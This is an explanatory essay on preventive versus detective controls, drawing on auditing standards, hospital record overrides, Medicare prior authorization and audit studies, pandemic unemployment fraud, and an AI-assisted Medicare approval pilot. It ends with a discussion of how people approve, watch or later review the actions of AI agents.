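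Repair is harder still when an action affects people or machines outside the system. Povey left network communications for future work because it wasn't clear how to compensate for them. No one can make a competitor forget a customer list, which is a serious problem for a theory about file sharing. Johnson and colleagues reply that central rules can't stop a determined person from copying a file she can read. That is true, but the rules can limit how many people can read it. If only ten of 500 employees can open the customer list, the other 490 can't leak it without help.

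### Does blocking make people work less hard?

People who comply with a control may still resent it. *The Hidden Benefits of Control* (Samet, 2020) reviews experiments on this. In 2006, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that participants put in less total effort when a manager chose to require a minimum than when there was no minimum. A random requirement did not have this effect. In 2013, Margaret Christ found that people react badly when a control reduces their autonomy and suggests that their manager distrusts them. If they don't know who imposed it, they tend to give the manager the benefit of the doubt.

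Samet tested whether competition between colleagues changes the reaction. Students worked in groups, with three playing employees and one playing the manager. The employees did a task and reported their own results, which they could exaggerate unless the manager required accurate reports. Afterward, the employees could do further work that helped or harmed the manager.

When the rule was free to impose, every manager imposed it, and employees in strong competition rewarded their managers more than those in weak competition did. Samet attributes this to competitors valuing a rule that stops their rivals from cheating. But when managers had to pay $6 to impose the rule, employees in strong competition rewarded them less for it, contrary to his prediction. Employees can evidently see the same rule as fair or unfair depending on the circumstances.

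*Finding the Cost of Control* (2013), a working paper on a large laboratory experiment, suggests that harmful reactions are less common than the earlier results imply. Imposing an enforceable contract left the employer worse off only in a special case.

Most of this research compares control with no control, but firms often have to choose between blocking errors and checking for them later. *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation* (Christ, Emett and colleagues, 2012) addresses that choice directly. A later paper by two of the same researchers and others, *The effects of different types of internal controls on self-control* (Allen, Heninger and colleagues, 2019), reports three experiments with 462 participants. The experiments compared preventive controls with detective controls that gave either immediate or delayed feedback. The type of control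 had no significant effect on participants' self-control or ethical judgments. This is some evidence against the idea that blocking makes people less willing to behave well, though the experiments didn't measure how much work people do.

Christ, Emett and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation or feedback*, studied tasks with more than one dimension, such as clerical work that has to be both fast and accurate. They found that performance can be higher when a firm pays for one dimension and gives feedback on the other than when it pays for both. A detective control can supply that feedback without making anyone wait for permission, provided somebody tells the workers the results.

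Evidence from a real business also suggests that employees don't necessarily respond badly to control. *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* reports a field experiment in which an auto-repair firm gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20% higher, about the same effect as raising the mechanics' commission by 10%. However, a monitored checklist is much less disruptive than an approval, because a mechanic can complete it without waiting for a manager.

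## What do firms do when the normal control cannot be used?

A firm may be unable to block errors in advance because it has too few staff to split a job between two people, or an old machine that can't run the required software. It then needs a substitute, called a compensating control. Other organizations could use the normal control but let people skip it for small purchases or in emergencies. In both cases, somebody usually has to check the results afterward, and the arrangement fails if nobody does.

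### How auditors judge a substitute

When an auditor of a listed company finds a gap in its controls, she has to decide whether it is a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the company will neither prevent nor catch in time an error large enough to matter to investors. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB standard, she should consider compensating controls, but they reduce the severity of the gap only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect an error of that size. A gap can be severe even if it hasn't yet led to an error, because severity depends on what could happen.

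When a firm reviews spending after the fact, the threshold for investigating has to be low enough to catch small errors that accumulate. Suppose an error of $500,000 would be material, and a buyer can both order goods and approve the bills. The finance director compares spending with the budget every month and investigates any difference above $50,000, a tenth of the material amount. The buyer could overpay a friend's company by $45,000 a month without triggering an investigation, and the total would reach $540,000 in a year.

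The auditor also needs evidence that the review takes place and that the reviewer is competent to do it. The PCAOB ranks tests by how much evidence they usually provide, from least to most: asking people about the control, watching them do it, inspecting the paperwork, and repeating the work. Asking is never enough by itself. Twelve signed monthly reports are better evidence, but an auditor who repeats the comparison for June may find a $70,000 difference that the director didn't ask about before signing.

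Companies that handle payment cards face a stricter test under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). According to SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI*, a substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defense. It must also be in proportion to the added risk and go beyond what the standard already requires. For example, a shop that can't update the software on an old payment terminal can't use a firewall as the substitute if the standard already requires that firewall.

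The council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* also requires a company that uses a substitute to have a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint, such as an old system that nobody can update. The council's *Items Noted For Improvement (INFI)* specifies that convenience for the sake of pleasing customers doesn't count. A company can't use a substitute retroactively. If it forgot a required security scan in March, it can't make up for this with another measure in July. An assessor who helped design the substitute may not assess it, according to *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

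AS 2201 covers how well a substitute control works, while the card standard also requires the company to explain why it needs one. Many of the choices in the invoice example would fail the card standard, because the firm audits payments only to avoid the cost of approving them. Detective controls may also fail to provide a level of defense similar to that of the original control. If a thief copies 10,000 card numbers and the company finds out a month later, it can't get them back.

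### A five-person firm

If a small company can't separate its accounting duties, AS 2201 tells auditors to evaluate the controls it uses instead. Private firms don't have to meet this standard, but their owners face the same problem.

A landscaping firm with five people might have its bookkeeper add suppliers to the payment software, enter their bills and send the money. On the fifth of each month, the owner would read the previous month's bank statement and a report of every supplier the bookkeeper added or changed.

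| What happens | What the owner sees | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper invents a supplier and pays it | An unfamiliar name in both documents | Caught, if she asks for proof of the work |
| He replaces a real supplier's bank details with his own | A familiar name on the statement, but a changed account in the report | Caught, if she phones the supplier |
| A swindler poses as a supplier and emails him new bank details | The same | Caught, but the money has probably gone |
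| A real supplier overcharges by $300 a month and shares the money with him | Nothing unusual | Missed |
| He buys tools for himself at the firm's usual shop | Nothing unusual | Missed |

The owner has to get both documents without the bookkeeper's help, because the bookkeeper could alter them. The report must also list every change. If it shows only the details on file at the end of the month, the bookkeeper could enter his own account number on the 10th, pay himself and restore the original number on the 11th.

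Now suppose he invents a supplier on 1 March and pays it $1,500 every week from 2 March. The owner's first chance to notice is on 5 April, by which time he has taken $7,500. If she misses it then, she is less likely to notice later, because the supplier won't appear in the next report of changes and she will have already seen its name on a bank statement.

If she has a 70% chance of noticing at the first review but only a 10% chance at each later one, she will need four reviews on average to catch him. There is about a 9% chance that she won't catch him in a year of monthly reviews, in which case he will have taken nearly $80,000. If she had a 70% chance at every review, she would need only 1.4 on average and would almost certainly catch him within a year.

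The owner could improve her odds by choosing ten established suppliers every quarter and asking for proof of what they delivered. It would be even better to approve new suppliers and changes to bank details herself, before the bookkeeper can make any payments to them. The firm may have only three or four of these a month, and one bad entry can lead to dozens of bad payments. She can't separate every duty in a five-person firm, but separating this one would take her only a few minutes a month.

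### Purchase cards

Larger firms also give up advance approval when purchases are small. An employee who needs a $60 part would normally submit a request, wait for a manager to approve it and have the purchasing department place an order. With a purchase card, a payment card issued by her employer, she can buy the part immediately. At the end of the month she matches her receipts to the card statement, and her manager reviews and signs the statement.

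This arrangement keeps some preventive controls. The firm can limit each purchase and each month's total, and it can block certain types of shop. Suppose the monthly limit is $3,000 and the manager finishes reviewing each statement a month after it arrives. A dishonest employee could then spend $6,000 before anyone noticed. With the costs in the invoice example, approval is worthwhile only for losses above about $9,500. The monthly limit keeps the possible loss below that level, so a later review is cheaper.

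An employee can evade the purchase limit by paying for an $1,800 tool in two installments of $900. A search for repeated purchases from the same shop would find this easily, but detecting other abuses requires someone to look at the receipts. A manager with 15 cardholders who each make 20 purchases a month has 300 purchases to review. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. If she spends ten seconds on each, she finishes in under an hour, and nobody can tell from her signature how carefully she reviewed them.

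### Overriding a refusal in a hospital

This problem is harder for hospitals, because refusing access could harm a patient. "Break-the-glass" access lets a clinician open a record that the system would otherwise block. The American Medical Association says that the user must provide extra authentication and a specific reason, and that security or compliance staff monitor each access.

Most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, but health systems usually allow it, according to the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014). Strict rules for treatment are hard to write because a patient's diagnosis may change several times, and each change can involve new departments.

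The record system at Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway let staff override its normal access rules in two ways. "Blue light" access was for emergencies, and "green light" access was for legitimate needs that the rules didn't cover. In August and September 2013, staff used the overrides 33,577 times, mostly for ordinary work. Only 180 of these uses were for emergencies. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight.

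Other hospitals had similar results. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Hystad, citing later work by one of that study's researchers, reports that in one month staff at eight hospitals used the ordinary override for 17% of record views.

### How exceptions become routine

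If each review took five minutes, reviewing all of Sørlandet's overrides would take about 1,400 hours a month, the work of nearly nine full-time staff. Reviewing only the emergency overrides would take less than eight hours. A hospital that keeps its emergency override separate and rarely used can therefore check every use, but it can't check every use of an override that secretaries need every few days.

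*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), examined how four hospital trusts handled access to patient records. Staff at Oslo University Hospital looked up records more than 100 million times a year. The hospital reviewed the logs of well-known patients twice a year, and also checked logs when patients complained. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital estimated about ten a year. Only the Bergen trust reported a monthly review of emergency access.

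All four trusts said their methods were unsuitable for detecting snooping. The auditors concluded that discovering any snooping would be almost a matter of chance. Three of the trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, so their detective control existed on paper.

The reasons staff gave for overrides were little help to a reviewer. Staff chose from a preset list that often didn't fit their situation, and all four systems also accepted any word or character as a reason. At Sørlandet, the most common choice, "internal control/quality assurance", accounted for 30% of overrides. Hystad also cites a study at another Norwegian hospital in which a third of the heaviest override users did not choose a reason deliberately.

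The four trusts also didn't regularly check whether people still needed their access. None had a routine for removing it when employees changed jobs internally, and some employees had access they didn't know about. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one person used the ordinary override, the patient's record became available to other staff for 24 hours.

An exception can also become part of the normal rule. Staff at Sørlandet complained that frequent overrides were cumbersome, and the hospital gave them broader standing access than it originally wanted. This meant fewer overrides, but also removed the warning that someone was looking at an unusual record.

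Automated dispensing cabinets, which store medicines on hospital wards, have a similar problem. A nurse can use an override to take a medicine before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes "habitual overriding" in cases that aren't urgent. Poor training, confusing procedures and queues at the cabinets contribute to it. The review suggests having doctors write prescriptions promptly, so nurses have less need to override.

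### Can software do the reviewing?

Some hospitals now use software to select cases for people to review. At the University of Michigan Health System, one record system produced more than four million log entries in a week. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes that software look for an ordinary reason for each access, such as the patient's appointment with the doctor who opened the record. Staff would then need to review only the accesses for which the software found no such reason.

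Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018) describes a system that checked over 30 million accesses a day. Its privacy office investigated 20 to 40 cases a month and had found 237 violations. If these all came from the two and a half years since the office began using the system, roughly 20% to 40% of the cases were violations. At that rate, a reviewer has good reason to keep reading carefully. In the invoice example, only about one held payment in 23 was harmful.

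These figures don't show how many violations the software missed. A pilot at Oslo University Hospital analyzed about 7.3 million lookups, gave 150 of them especially high scores and sent 29 to managers. Hystad reports that when Økland and colleagues surveyed 264 staff at the same hospital in 2011, 13.6% admitted having read patient information without a professional reason. The survey and the pilot covered different periods, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them. Still, 29 is a small number for a hospital where perhaps one employee in seven has done this at some point.

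### Why keep an override at all?

Strictly refusing access also causes serious problems. In 2008, Andresen and Aasland surveyed 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Hystad reports that 26.5% said a lack of access had prevented them from doing part of their work. Without an override, these people would have to find somebody else with access, borrow a password or go without the information. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 employees at a multinational company, notes that the people who make security decisions often don't see such problems.

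An override puts the right name in the log, unlike a borrowed password, but it doesn't eliminate password sharing. Riksrevisjonen found that employees had lent each other passwords at two of the four trusts, even though both had an override. In Oslo, employees had done this in three of the four departments the auditors tested.

Logging can also discourage people from reading information they need. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log could identify them. A detective control can therefore cause something like a false positive without blocking anyone, and the hospital won't have a record of it because the person never opened the file.

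Emergency access is a security risk if someone steals an account that has it. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) criticizes organizations that give a few emergency accounts permanent access to everything. It recommends accounts that can only request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and the security team gets an immediate alert. This might work for a server failure if enough approvers are on call, but it would be dangerous when a doctor is treating an unconscious patient and needs the record before several people could approve the request.

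## What happened when the same problem was met by detection and by blocking?

Firms rarely publish what their controls cost or save, but the US government publishes a good deal about Medicare, its health insurance program for older and disabled people. Medicare has used lawsuits, audits and advance approval against unnecessary spending, and economists have measured what each achieved.

### Why Medicare usually pays first

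Traditional Medicare pays doctors, hospitals and other providers for the services they bill. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the process in its chapter *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026). In fiscal year 2023, private contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims worth $431.5 billion, or less than $400 each on average. By law, they must pay a "clean" claim, one that has no errors or omissions and needs no further investigation, within 30 days or owe the provider interest. If a nurse spent five minutes on every claim, Medicare would need about 50,000 full-time nurses.

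Software does most of the checking before medical claims are paid. It rejects exact duplicates and holds near-duplicates for review, since two claims for the same procedure on the same day may be for the patient's left and right sides. It also applies more than 4.5 million rules about which combinations of services and which quantities make sense. For example, a limit on quantity would stop a bill for trimming 13 toenails.

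These checks can't establish whether the patient needed the treatment, because that usually depends on medical records the contractor hasn't seen. Reviewers ask for the records for a small share of claims, traditionally after payment. If the records don't support the claim, the contractor tries to get the money back. This is known as "pay and chase".

Medicare also measures the errors its controls miss, which few firms can afford to do. Reviewers examine a random sample of claims each year, about 37,500 in 2025. From this sample, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, estimated that $28.8 billion, or 6.55% of traditional Medicare's spending in fiscal year 2025, was improper.

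Most of the $28.8 billion is not known to be fraud. Missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68% of it. Some of those payments were probably for proper care by providers who failed to send the right notes, in which case Medicare lost nothing by paying. The other 32%, about $9 billion, includes honest billing mistakes and unnecessary care. The review may also miss fraud when the paperwork is perfect, so the total could overstate or understate the amount of fraud.

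Medicare's recovery auditors, private firms that review claims after payment, recover little by comparison. In fiscal year 2024 they identified $227.8 million in savings, less than 1% of a year's improper payments. But this figure leaves out anything that providers did not bill because they feared an audit.

Medicare blocks much less often. In 2023, less than 1% of its spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services, outpatient care and equipment, required prior authorization, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. MedPAC reports that spending fell where Medicare introduced prior authorization, by 21% for a group of often cosmetic procedures between 2020 and 2024, and by 85% for braces between 2021 and 2024. These figures compare spending before and after, so they don't show how much it would have changed without prior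 authorization.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

The best direct comparison of detection and blocking involves ambulance rides to dialysis. People with kidney failure typically visit a clinic three times a week for dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if any other way of traveling would endanger the patient. Some companies still carried people who could have taken a taxi, and prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride. Between 2003 and 2014, the number of non-emergency rides more than tripled, while the number of patients grew by 54%.

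In *Ambulance Taxis*, Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of two government responses to these rides. Prosecutors and whistleblowers filed 69 lawsuits, 43 criminal and 26 civil, in 26 of the country's 94 federal judicial districts. Medicare also introduced prior authorization in three states in December 2014, and in five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016. Companies there had to document a patient's medical need before Medicare would pay for regular rides.

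Because the lawsuits and the new rule came to different places at different times, the researchers could compare the trend in each affected district with the trend elsewhere. They estimated the average effects over the following two years:

| Government response | Medicare payments for rides | Number of rides |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Down 68% | Down about 60% |
| First criminal case in a district | Down 19% | Down 24% |
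| First civil case in a district | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper's introduction gives 68% as the fall in rides, but its detailed estimates attach that figure to payments.

A fall this large could have included rides that patients needed. The researchers checked missed dialysis sessions, hospital stays and deaths, and found no evidence of harm. Their estimates rule out a drop in dialysis sessions of 0.6% or more. The results were similar for patients who had taken at least 100 rides before the rule began, who had the most to lose. The people who still rode afterward also tended to be sicker, as one would expect if the rule mainly stopped people who didn't need an ambulance.

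The rule also cost little compared with the spending it controlled. A patient who used ambulances in a given month took about 20 one-way rides that month, which cost Medicare roughly $4,000. A request for approval costs the company up to about $30 to prepare, and one approval covers many rides. CMS's chief actuary expected nationwide prior authorization to cost $38.1 million in its first year and $28.6 million a year after that. Eliason and colleagues estimate that the rule saved more than $300 million in its first two years in the pilot states alone.

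Improper rides were common, too. A government review in 2006 found that 20% of all non-emergency ambulance transports failed to meet Medicare's requirements. If one action in five is harmful, blocking is the better choice under the invoice formula, whatever the size of the loss, because pursuing every bad case afterward costs more than requiring approval for every action in advance.

The government could sue these companies throughout the period, so the study measures what prior authorization added to an existing threat of prosecution. It can't show what would happen if a payer relied on prior authorization and never prosecuted anyone. It also compares prior authorization with lawsuits, which are among the slowest and most expensive ways to correct an error.

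### Why the lawsuits did so little

Eliason and colleagues give two main reasons, one of which is that the companies often couldn't pay. The law allows civil penalties of up to three times the amount overbilled, but a company can spend the money and close before the government collects. In the 27 cases the researchers could check, the government recovered an average of less than $1.2 million, or 51% of what the defendants owed. In 11 of them, it recovered less than 20%.

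This helps explain why criminal cases had more effect than civil ones. A court can jail an owner who has no money left. Medicare's payments to companies facing criminal charges fell nearly to zero, while companies facing civil suits carried on much as before.

The other reason is that few companies could expect a lawsuit. The researchers estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Prosecutors brought criminal cases against 28 of them (2.4%), and 44 (3.8%) faced civil cases. Such fraud is hard to prove afterward. In one case, prosecutors used video of supposedly bedridden patients walking. Prosecutors also had little chance to specialize. Among federal prosecutors who had ever led a health care fraud case, the median had handled five criminal ones in their career.

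The companies that faced lawsuits had received an estimated $5.4 million each from Medicare. Given the low chance of a lawsuit and the amount the government usually recovered, a fraudulent company could expect to lose about $72,000, or 1.3% of what it had received. The 51% recovery figure is much higher because it leaves out the companies that nobody sued.

Economists have often favored lawsuits because they don't require anyone to check honest firms in advance, but that advantage depends on finding offenders and making them pay. The researchers calculated that even a civil suit against every fraudulent company would have deterred fraud less than prior authorization did.

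Firms that lose money to their own employees have similar trouble recovering it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. In its 2024 report, which covers 1,921 cases, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, more than three times the exposure window of the furniture maker's duplicate payment. The median loss was $145,000. In the association's surveys over the years, around half of the victims had recovered nothing. The survey doesn't measure how long undiscovered frauds last, because it leaves them out.

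### When audits worked

Hospitals responded much more strongly to the threat of detection. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2023) studied Medicare's recovery audits of hospital stays. The audits expanded sharply in 2011, when auditors gained the power to reclaim payments for unnecessary stays. At the program's peak, auditors reviewed 4% of hospital admissions. They kept 9% to 12.5% of the payments they corrected. A hospital that lost an audit had to return the payment but owed no further penalty.

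Four auditing firms each covered a different part of the country, and some audited much more aggressively than others. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of the boundaries between those areas. For example, auditors reviewed 1.44% of stays at one Oklahoma hospital and an average of 5.42% at its neighbors across the Kansas border. For each extra percentage point of stays that auditors reviewed in 2011, a hospital's Medicare admissions fell by about 2% within a year or so, and they stayed lower even after Medicare cut back the audits.

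Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on auditing. About 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and only 11% came from payments Medicare reclaimed. Shi's figures imply that Medicare would have saved about $21 per dollar even if it had later returned all the money it reclaimed. A payer that judges its audits by the amount they recover could therefore abandon a very profitable program.

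Neither of the two problems that made lawsuits ineffective against ambulance companies applied to hospitals. The average hospital received $32 million a year from Medicare for inpatient stays and couldn't easily close to avoid a debt. It could also be fairly sure that an auditor would come, since auditors had reviewed at least one stay at 96% of hospitals by 2020. Losing the payment was enough to deter hospitals because they had already spent money treating the patient.

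Some hospitals responded by installing software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while staff are deciding whether to admit her. Medicare's detective control thus led these hospitals to adopt preventive controls. Unlike approval by Medicare, the software check doesn't require waiting for anyone outside the hospital, which already has the patient's record.

For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance. Most of this was a one-time increase in 2011, which suggests they were paying for things like software rather than ongoing correspondence with auditors.

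To test whether patients were harmed, Shi used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. If a patient's time in the hospital, counting from arrival, included two midnights, auditors could no longer question whether the stay was necessary. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. would reach the second midnight after 25 hours, and one who arrived at 1 a.m. after 47. Hospitals therefore faced a greater audit risk for patients who arrived just after midnight.

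In Florida, emergency departments began admitting fewer of these patients. Those with conditions of moderate severity became up to 25% less likely to be admitted, but they were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is reassuring, although the data didn't include deaths, and a patient can be harmed by a wrong decision without returning.

Hospitals also complained about the audits and filed appeals. In 2011, 57% of the manual reviews found nothing wrong, and another 6% found that Medicare had paid too little. In 2014, Medicare offered to return part of the money it had reclaimed if hospitals dropped their appeals, and by 2015 it had paused the program to review the complaints. The study doesn't compare audits with prior authorization for the same hospital stays, so it can't show which would have saved more.

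### Do providers prefer to be checked later?

Medicare let rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama and Pennsylvania choose whether to have every claim reviewed before they submitted it or after Medicare paid. MedPAC reports that 94% chose the earlier review. Most home health agencies in a similar program made the same choice. If waiting were the main drawback of a preventive control, we would expect providers to prefer the later review.

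These reviews don't delay treatment. The provider can start caring for the patient while it waits for an answer, and it learns whether Medicare will pay before it submits the bill. A later audit might require it to return money it had already spent on staff. An honest firm can therefore find the uncertainty of being checked afterward more burdensome than a preventive check that lets work continue.

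After six months, providers with a good record could move to lighter checks, such as a review of 5% of their claims before payment or a random sample afterward. Medicare is stricter with some new providers. In six states, it now reviews claims from newly enrolled hospices before paying them. By June 2025, it had reviewed 668 hospices and expelled 122 from the program. A new company may be planning to take the money and close, as others have, so Medicare has good reason to check claims before sending money it may never get back.

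Early review doesn't always save much, however. Payments to the rehabilitation hospitals changed by only 4% between 2023 and 2024.

### Drug approvals and the care people go without

Prior authorization for dialysis rides stopped a service that many patients didn't need. Drugs are harder to judge, because a patient may benefit from an expensive drug even if a cheaper one would also help.

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied Medicare's drug insurance, which private insurers provide. Medicare often assigns low-income patients to a plan at random if they don't choose one. Two similar people taking the same drug can therefore be in different plans, one of which requires prior authorization for it. About 91% of patients stayed in their assigned plans, so the researchers could treat the assignment much like an experiment.

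Prior authorization reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients it deterred took another drug of the same type, and the rest took none. Using a model of drug demand, the researchers estimated that if Medicare banned these restrictions, drug spending would rise by $96 per patient a year, or 3.6%, while paperwork costs would fall by only about $10. They couldn't observe paperwork costs directly, so they based that estimate on earlier studies.

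On these figures, the process saved insurers far more on drugs than it cost, so complaints about bureaucracy overlook most of its effect. The paperwork is still a large burden for doctors, whose offices spent an average of 20.4 staff hours per doctor per week on such requests in 2009, across all insurers. Insurers also chose which drugs to restrict, and extending the requirement to every unrestricted drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved. A firm follows the same reasoning when it requires approval for large payments but checks only a sample of small ones.

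But the $96 is what the insurers saved, and some patients lost drugs they valued. Low-income patients in the program pay almost nothing for their drugs, so the researchers estimated what the drugs were worth from the choices of similar people who had to pay for them. The lost drugs were worth about $56 per patient a year if the rule stopped only the people who valued them least, and about $207 if it stopped people at random.

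Subtracting these amounts and the $10 of paperwork from the $96 leaves a gain of about $30 in the first case and a loss of about $121 in the second. This calculation treats the whole price of a drug as a cost to society, although part of it is profit for the manufacturer. It also uses what people will pay for a drug as an imperfect measure of how much it helps them.

Health data would be more convincing, but they were inconclusive. Brot and colleagues could not rule out that prior authorization seriously harmed patients' health, or that it significantly improved it. Their study therefore provides stronger evidence in the dispute over paperwork than in the one over care. Insurers can show that prior authorization saves money without knowing whether they are refusing the right people.

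### When help can't wait

Delay is especially harmful in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, millions of Americans lost their jobs within weeks. Congress created new unemployment benefits, including one for self-employed people that at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. State offices paid quickly and left much of the checking for later.

GAO later estimated that fraud in the unemployment programs during the pandemic totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion. The Labor Department, which oversees the programs, said this estimate was too high. By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion of fraud and recovered $1.2 billion.

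The states had therefore recovered about 23% of the fraud they had identified but only about 1% of what GAO thought had occurred. Even if the true total were $50 billion, half of GAO's lower estimate, they would have recovered 2.4%. The 1% figure is close to the 1.3% that a fraudulent ambulance company could expect to lose. In both cases the money had gone to people who were hard to find or unable to repay it.

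Eliason and colleagues cite other emergency programs with similar results. The US government lost an estimated $8 billion or more to fraud, waste and abuse while rebuilding Iraq, and lawsuits recovered less than $200 million. The Small Business Administration's inspector general partly blamed fraudulent pandemic loans on inadequate checks before payment.

This makes a strong case for blocking, but most of the benefits went to people who needed them. GAO's range amounts to roughly 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid, so states sent out about $6 to $8 in other payments for every dollar of fraud. If a check of identity and past employment had stopped 70% of the fraud, it would have saved 9 to 12 cents for each dollar of other benefits. A check that delayed every payment would have been worthwhile only if the delay did less harm than that.

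But a check normally delays only the first payments. If someone waits three weeks for approval and receives benefits for 20 weeks, only 15% of her money is late. The check would then be worthwhile if the delay caused less than about 60 to 80 cents of harm per late dollar. The harm would probably be well below this for a person with savings, but it could exceed the payment itself for a tenant facing eviction.

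The case for blocking depends heavily on whether the states could have checked people quickly. If overwhelmed offices had taken 13 weeks, the acceptable harm would have fallen to between 13 and 19 cents per dollar paid late, and many more people would have run out of money.

States could also have limited the losses without making anyone wait, for example by paying the first week or two immediately and finishing the check before paying more. A thief would still have got something, but far less than from months of payments. The monthly limit on a purchase card limits losses in a similar way.

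### Medicare's test of AI-assisted approval

In January 2026, Medicare began testing whether AI can make advance approval faster and cheaper. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), applies to parts of traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

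CMS chose the services for WISeR partly because they might endanger patients who don't need them. Pay and chase works especially badly for this kind of harm. MedPAC describes a Michigan cancer specialist who gave chemotherapy to people who didn't have cancer. A court can order such a doctor to repay Medicare, but the patients have already suffered the effects. WISeR excludes emergencies and services for which a long delay would put the patient at substantial risk.

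Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A doctor may skip the request and treat the patient first, but the company will then review the case before Medicare pays. Both options are preventive controls on Medicare's spending, but the second is a detective control for patient safety because the treatment has already taken place. It also moves the financial risk to the doctor, who may not be paid for the treatment.

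The first study of the results compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections fell 15% compared with the trend elsewhere, and the other services in the study fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which suggests the program caused the difference.

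The decline in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the decline in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements, or the companies may have fixed problems with their systems. If early breakdowns caused much of the initial decline, part of that decline reflected delayed care rather than the removal of wasteful care.

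There were breakdowns. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, though it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it. In Ohio, the online portal for requests was still not working in early February. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed the rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems.

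Patients and doctors also complained of long waits. An April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals found that procedures once completed in about two weeks now needed four to eight weeks just for approval. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that about 1,000 pages of government records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Cohen's organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain the records.

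Federal health officials say in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs. The letters to the companies don't show how many patients lost care they needed, and the study of health records can't distinguish necessary treatment from waste. Neither gives the program's total savings or the cost to doctors. Michael Barnett, a doctor and co-author of the study, questions whether the extra work will be worthwhile if it changes little about who gets care.

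These problems reflect the companies' systems and staffing more than how well AI can judge a medical request. A program can analyze a record in seconds, but the patient may still wait three weeks for a letter. CMS also requires a human clinician to review every denial, so how long a denial takes depends partly on how many clinicians the company employs.

Another problem is that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so a company can profit from refusing necessary care as well as wasteful care. CMS lowers the pay of companies that score poorly on quality and pays nothing for refusals that patients overturn on appeal. But some patients don't appeal, and the company can still be paid for wrongly refusing their care.

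## Are users of AI agents already moving from approval to later checking?

Firms that use AI agents must decide when a person should check what the agents do. Software developers were the first to face this decision on a large scale, and many have stopped approving each action. Firms that use agents in finance, retail or office work have mostly been more cautious.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

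Suppose the furniture maker asks an agent to delete the suppliers it no longer uses from its list of 400 and email the rest to confirm their bank details. The clerk could make the agent ask before every change. He could let it run, watch the changes on his screen and stop it if something looks wrong. Or he could go to lunch and compare the old list with the new one when he gets back.

Suppose the agent wrongly treats every supplier that hasn't sent an invoice this year as inactive. If the clerk approves each change and is paying attention, he loses no suppliers. If he watches the agent work, he may lose two or three before he notices and stops it. If he checks after lunch, the agent has already deleted 60. He can restore them from a backup, but he can't take back any emails the agent has sent.

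Watching an agent work is therefore a detective control for its first mistake and a preventive control for later ones. People often call all of these arrangements "human in the loop", but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each one gives the person different information. For example, someone who approves only the agent's plan can't catch a wrong value in a later command.

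### An early case for checking afterward

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GOEX* that people should often judge what an agent has done instead of what it proposes to do. They called this "post-facto validation". Agents usually act by writing code or commands, which are hard to read, and a person may recognize a wrong result more easily than a wrong line of code.

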